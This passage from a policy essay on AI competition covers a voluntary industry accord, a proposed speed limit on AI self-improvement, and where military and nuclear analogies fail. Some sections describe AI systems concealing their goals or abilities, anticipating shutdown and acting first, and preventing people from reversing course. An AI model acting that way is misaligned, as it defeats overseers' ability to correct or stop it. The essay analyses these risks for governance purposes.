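The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards. The accord states that it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

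These controls could have helped at OpenAI, where an outside evaluator might have recognised the significance of the unauthorised traffic in May, two months before the company did. METR and Redwood's later discoveries show that outsiders can find weaknesses a laboratory has missed. Zuckerberg, who had resisted a general slowdown, called the accord "a significant positive step", presumably in part because it let Meta keep its own pace.

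But the accord has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement also has no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass very different examinations. Under the accord, an auditor can report a danger to the board committee but has no power to stop a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that outside oversight of AI usually has this problem, because evaluators can warn a company but only the company can decide to stop.

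The accord does not limit speed either. A laboratory could satisfy all four layers and still use every new model immediately to build the next. Gan expects the laboratories to race as fast under the accord as without it. Controls make each step safer, whereas a speed limit gives people more time between steps and reduces the reward for hurrying. The two approaches work best together, since inspectors inside the companies could also check compliance with a speed limit.

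### From a voluntary delay to a proposed speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. A regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence, even if they have complied with the law.

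Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait. Work on safety is exempt.

Suppose a laboratory needs its newest model's help to build the next one, and the work takes 60 days. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 74 days and slows progress by about a fifth. A 90-day wait lengthens it to 150 days and slows progress by 60 percent. If AI later cut the work to 10 days, even the 14-day wait would more than double the length of the cycle. The rule would therefore matter most in an intelligence explosion, and Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. In practice, the laboratory could keep working with its older model during the wait, so the effect would be smaller.

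Such a rule would be hard to enforce from outside. The New Indian Express observes that satellites could count missiles for the arms treaties of the 1970s, but a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors inside the company could see the difference, but they would still have to decide which research counts as safety work, a decision Anthropic makes itself under its voluntary rule.

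Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an easier first step. Each laboratory would publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. These figures would show whether checking was falling behind. Publishing them would not slow anybody down, and a laboratory could do it without waiting for its rivals.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but rejects the strategy behind Anthropic. Amodei believes a leading company can draw others towards safer practices by example, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits that leading also speeds up the whole field and that a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's safety practices are not good enough to justify the extra speed. Amodei would answer that a company at the front has more influence, and he says rivals copy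 a practice once recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. This is his own account, and it has to be weighed against the visible acceleration in AI development.

Anthropic is using the delay to move staff to safety, security and related teams. Dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities have moved, and more than 100 others are following. A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. In early December OpenAI was training its frontier models again, Anthropic planned to start pretraining in January if it was satisfied with its security, and no law required either company to wait.

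## Where military analogies to AI competition break down

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026 mainly because of what their own systems had done. The commanders in the military cases did not have to worry that their weapons would pursue goals of their own. Holtzendorff, for example, risked only that his submarines would fail to starve Britain. Some lessons from those cases therefore do not apply to AI, and others apply only in part.

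A comparison can still be useful when the two cases differ. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. She found that many of them do not treat that history as a model to copy. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for policies that failed, or cite the 1946 plan for international control as evidence that governments will sometimes consider radical ideas.

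| Feature | Wars and arms races | AI competition | Lesson that still applies | Lesson that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | The enemy, or an accident | Also the product itself | Haste makes accidents more likely | Whoever wins is safe |
| End of the contest | Surrender, armistice or treaty | No clear end | Plan for a rival that is still competing when the window closes | Win first and be careful afterwards |
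| Competitors | Governments and their armed forces | Mostly private companies | People who profit from a race may exaggerate the threat | One order from the top can stop it |
| What they build | Ships, missiles and bombs | Software that rivals can copy, running on chips that outsiders can partly count | Limit what outsiders can see | A count shows who is ahead |
| Gains | Mostly at the rival's expense | Often shared | Both sides can save by accepting limits | A rival's progress is always a loss |
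| Overreach | Going beyond one's strength | Also going beyond one's ability to control the product | Success tempts leaders to go too far | More strength makes it safe to go on |

### When the product is the danger

Weapons have often harmed the side that made them. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens. The Center for a New American Security's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) notes that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 spread out of control and eventually hit Russia, which Western governments blame for launching it. But the anthrax had no aim, and NotPetya spread only as it was programmed to, whereas a misaligned AI could pursue a goal, anticipate attempts to stop it and conceal what it was doing.

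*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI competition to several cities racing their enemies to haul wooden horses through their own gates. Nobody knows whether a given horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers. The city that finishes first has won only if its horse holds treasure.

Grace argues that people can race even when speed does not serve their own interests, like champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. In an earlier article, for Time in 2023, she imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint too, and less carefully.

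The Trojan horse analogy shows why finishing first may not mean winning, but it omits the danger that each city's horse poses to the others. If the soldiers from any horse would go on to attack every city, a city that left its own horse outside would still be in danger from its neighbours' horses, like the state that waits in Tan's game. A sensible city would look inside its horse and try to persuade the others to do the same.

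Rendall and colleagues add that a security dilemma could arise between people and the AI itself. People who feared that a system was about to escape their control would want to shut it down at once. A system that expected this would have a reason to act first, even if both sides would rather cooperate. Naval arms control did not involve this risk, because the battleships scrapped under the 1922 treaty could not anticipate or resist it.

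A working American bomb would have removed the danger that the American government feared most in 1942, but an AI powerful enough to defeat a rival could be a greater danger than the rival. One lesson of the Manhattan Project still applies to AI researchers, who may accept risks in a race that they would normally avoid, as the scientists who built a reactor in Chicago did.

### A contest with no agreed end

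Nobody can name an event that would end the competition in AI, whereas many wars have had a definite end. Austria made peace with Prussia within two months of its defeat at Königgrätz, and even the Korean War stopped on a known date and along a known line. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) contrast AI competition with the space race, in which planting a flag on the Moon was a clear finish. They argue that a country could win at AI for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission.

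Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, divide the competition between the United States and China into five races:

1. to invent the most capable AI;
2. to put AI to use in the armed forces and intelligence services;
3. to spread it through the economy;
4. to supply the chips, data centres and standards that other countries use;
5. to the bottom, as both sides cut corners on safety.

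They want the United States to win the first four and stay out of the last. They think it leads narrowly in inventing AI but is weaker in other areas. For example, China installs more industrial robots than any other country.

A country can lose its lead in developing AI before it puts its models to use. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American armed forces can take more than 12 months to approve a model for national security work. If American laboratories were six months ahead, but the Pentagon needed 12 months to approve a model and the Chinese army needed four, the Chinese army would have an equivalent model in service after 10 months, two months before the Americans. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) expects a lasting division, with American companies ahead in the most advanced services while Chinese companies sell cheaper models abroad and put AI into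 machines and factories.

For now, a country that slows down at the AI frontier can still make progress in its factories, hospitals and exports, so it gives up less than an army that halts its advance. An advocate of a decisive lead could reply that there is only one race, because a good enough AI could design the robots and reorganise the army, and this may eventually be true.

The lack of an end to AI competition is a serious problem for a government that plans to hurry now and be careful once it has won, because its officials may never feel safe enough to slow down. Germany's leaders in 1917 at least had a date by which they expected to win, but they failed to plan for Britain fighting on after it.

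### Private companies as competitors

Governments fought the wars, though they did not always control their own forces. MacArthur defied his president, and Germany's generals overrode their chancellor. Private companies do most AI development, and they compete with domestic rivals as well as foreign ones. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, says Chinese laboratories fight one another for survival far more than they coordinate against the United States. One of them, MiniMax, earns about 70 percent of its revenue abroad. Graylin says neither the Chinese nor the American government knew much about DeepSeek's methods before the company became famous in January 2025. He adds that the Chinese state can still direct companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake.

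In 1991, President Bush could halt the ground war against Iraq with one order. A president who wanted to halt AI development would need legal power over companies whose investors and customers expect them to continue. Once a law granted that power, though, the government could enforce a limit on companies more easily than on a foreign army.

The lesson of the missile gap applies well to technology companies. The US Air Force gave high estimates of the Soviet missile force and stood to gain from the American build-up. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in the technology industry, which has privileged information about AI and benefits from policies that favour speed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from January 2025 in which Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told the new president that America must win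 "the AI War". Such warnings may be correct even when they benefit the people who give them, so governments need their own evidence.

### What outsiders can count

The naval treaty of 1922 worked partly because tonnage was a fair measure of a navy's strength, and AI has no equivalent measure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, but finds that this has not produced a lasting gap in capability. A navy with ten times its rival's tonnage did not have to worry that the rival would catch up within months.

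AI companies' ideas reach their rivals in many ways. Arbel and Tokson point out that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company can also help its rivals without revealing its methods. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, competitors learned that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own four months later. Every government likewise learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible, but a country still needed years to build the plants to make one.

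Hatz reports an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project. Ord expects that key ideas would leak even from laboratories as secure as Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind and the leader would have little time. A leader therefore can't safely put off its safety work until just before it builds the most powerful systems.

Chips are the nearest equivalent to missile silos because they are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. One study in Hatz's review concludes that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on chips. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can use it without repeating the training. Rendall and colleagues also expect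 that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Counting chips could support a limit for some years, but it would measure a country's capacity to train models rather than the quality of those models.

### Gains that rivals can share

In the Korean War, only one side could hold a given piece of territory at a time, but rival countries can both use much of what AI produces. If a Chinese laboratory builds a model that discovers a drug, American patients can take the drug. American companies already build on Chinese models. Graylin gives the example of Cursor, a maker of coding tools, which announced an advanced model of its own that turned out to be adapted from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

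Graylin compares the rivalry to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who can be trusted to stay, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. In his version, the United States pursues the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares by using AI widely. The analogy fits poorly because one country might well build superintelligence alone. It fits better if the stag is a superintelligence that people can control, and if learning to control it takes longer than either country would allow itself in a race.

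Some of the competition is still zero-sum. A larger Chinese share of the world market means a smaller American one, and a tool for breaking into a rival's networks helps one state by harming another. But other Chinese advances, such as progress in medicine or AI safety, can also benefit the United States.

### Two kinds of overreach

MacArthur's troops overreached near the Yalu because they were too few and too scattered to withstand the Chinese army. They might have held their ground with more soldiers and better supply lines, so in war extra strength can remedy overreach.

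An AI developer can also overreach by building a system it cannot control. Extra strength in chips, money and engineers may then make the problem worse, because it produces a more capable system sooner, while control methods may not improve as fast. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the developer would move further above the safety threshold.

An army that advances too far usually finds out when the enemy counterattacks, and it can sometimes retreat, as the UN forces did in Korea. An AI laboratory that goes too far may also get a warning, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But a system that can hide its abilities might give no warning, and a very capable one might prevent people from reversing course.

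Limited aims protect a country only against military overreach. Bismarck avoided a longer war by taking little from Austria. But a government could convincingly renounce any wish to dominate its rivals, build superintelligence as fast as it could for medicine and industry, and still lose control of it. To prevent that, the government would also have to limit its pace.

Financial overreach can also lead a company to overreach in what it releases. If it has promised to buy more computing power than its present revenue can pay for, it may be tempted to pay its bills by releasing systems it does not properly understand.

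### Where the comparison holds

The military cases are most useful for understanding how governments judge one another. American officials overestimated the number of Soviet missiles and expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. Governments have even less evidence for judging each other's AI. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its computers, so both sides could expect to win.

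Belief in a short window of opportunity is as dangerous in AI competition as it was in January 1917, when Germany chose unrestricted submarine warfare. A government that thinks it has one year before its rivals catch up has a reason to skip tests and avoid talks. It may be right about the year, as Admiral Holtzendorff was right about the poor harvest, but wrong about what it can achieve in that time.

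A security dilemma requires only that each side fear the other. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create such a dilemma by making each country's investment look aggressive to the other. In Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Edemilson Paraná describes how American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance, which Washington then treats as a reason for more restrictions. The Chinese state owns the magazine and wants the restrictions lifted, but Graylin, writing for an American institute, also thinks the restrictions have sped up China's search for alternatives.

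Limits on AI would probably shift competition to areas they didn't cover, as the limits on battleships and missile launchers did. Arbel and Tokson observe that Chinese laboratories have had to find ways to use scarce chips more efficiently. A treaty that capped the computing power for training would give both countries the same incentive, and better algorithms would be much harder for inspectors to detect than data centres. But the result might be safer if a cap on the most powerful models led companies to compete over how well they could apply existing ones.

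### If AI can improve itself

Unlike weapons, AI systems can help develop their successors, and they already help with AI research. This strengthens the case for pursuing a lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes one view in which an intelligence explosion would make even a small lead insurmountable. If this view is right, the four-year atomic monopoly is a poor guide to how long an AI lead would last, and relying on such precedents would lead us to undervalue winning.

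Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, always six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable. If an intelligence explosion then shortens the leader's doubling time to one month, after six months it will be 64 times as capable as the follower, which will only be beginning its own explosion.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that growth would continue at such a pace. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, and they think rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. But self-improvement alone would not close the gap, because a follower six months behind on the same path stays six months behind until the leader slows down. If the leader reaches a limit, the follower catches up six months later. The leader's advantage might therefore be enormous but brief. To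 make it permanent, the leader would have to use it against its rival before then, and the rival might have nuclear weapons.

Leaks would further shorten the time a lead lasts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development with separate measures of how much a developer's improvements speed up its own work and how much they spread to other developers. A lead should last longer if most improvements stay with the developer that made them.

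Some technological leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give two examples, stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the finest chips. Both depend on expensive factories and on skills that engineers cannot easily write down. A leader that used superintelligence to build new industries might gain a similar lead, which nobody could copy by stealing a file.

Turning a lead in AI into military power would take time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates how fast AI improves from how fast it changes the economy, and warns that AI could improve faster than governments can follow even if the economy changes slowly. The leading country might then have superhuman software but an ordinary army, and very little experience of controlling the software.

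CNAS accepts that the American nuclear lead was very short, but still recommends "decisive technical superiority" in AI because it thinks cooperation with China is unlikely. Advocates who expect an AI lead to last longer than the nuclear one need evidence from AI research, because the history of earlier weapons can't show that it will.

### Questions for any military analogy

The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May studied how American officials used history. According to The New York Review of Books, they supported President Truman's decision to defend South Korea in June 1950 but criticised his tendency to draw false analogies. Truman compared the invasion with the aggression of the 1930s, which gave him a reason to resist it but could not help him decide where to stop.

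War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight* describes Neustadt and May's remedy. Officials should list what they know, what is unclear and what they presume, and then list the similarities and differences between the present and the past. May wanted at least three of each. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* points out that anyone who calls a crisis another Munich has already decided that the differences are unimportant, including the fact that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons.

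For AI, five questions would cover most of the problems:

1. What does the analogy recommend, and on which likeness does the recommendation depend?
2. What do officials know about their rival, and what do they only presume?
3. What are the three most important likenesses and differences?
4. Could the thing the winner gains harm the winner?
5. Does another case with the same likeness point the other way?

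The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI is a good test of the military analogy. The proposal depends on there being a hostile rival that might get there first. American officials know that Chinese laboratories are close behind, but it is unclear whether the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence. The proposal also depends on the presumptions that AGI would be decisive and that it would obey the United States.

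AI development resembles the race to build the atomic bomb in at least three ways: scientists expect a technology of enormous power, intelligence about the rival is poor, and spies will try to steal the results. But in 1942 the United States was already at war with Germany, and Germany could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The bomb also needed government money, whereas companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen points out that it would have mattered greatly if Germany had built the bomb first, but that coming second or third mattered less in the Cold War. The analogy would therefore fit best if the United States and China were already in a struggle like the Second World War, which they are not.

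The proposal is weakest on whether AGI could harm whoever wins the race to build it. Before the first atomic test, physicists could calculate that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has a comparable calculation showing that people would keep control of AGI.

During the missile gap, Americans also feared a programme they could not see, but they needed better intelligence more than a thousand missiles. The political scientist Alexander George warned that drawing lessons from a single case is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* relies mainly on nuclear precedents, partly because several comparisons would have fragmented its argument. That is understandable in a short paper, but a government deciding whether to race can look at more than one case.

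The Manhattan Project is still a good argument for protecting American laboratories from spies and for finding out what China is doing. It also suggests that a government should decide before it starts a project what evidence would make it stop, which Groves never did. It is an argument for building AGI quickly only if AGI would give its builder a decisive advantage and obey that builder.
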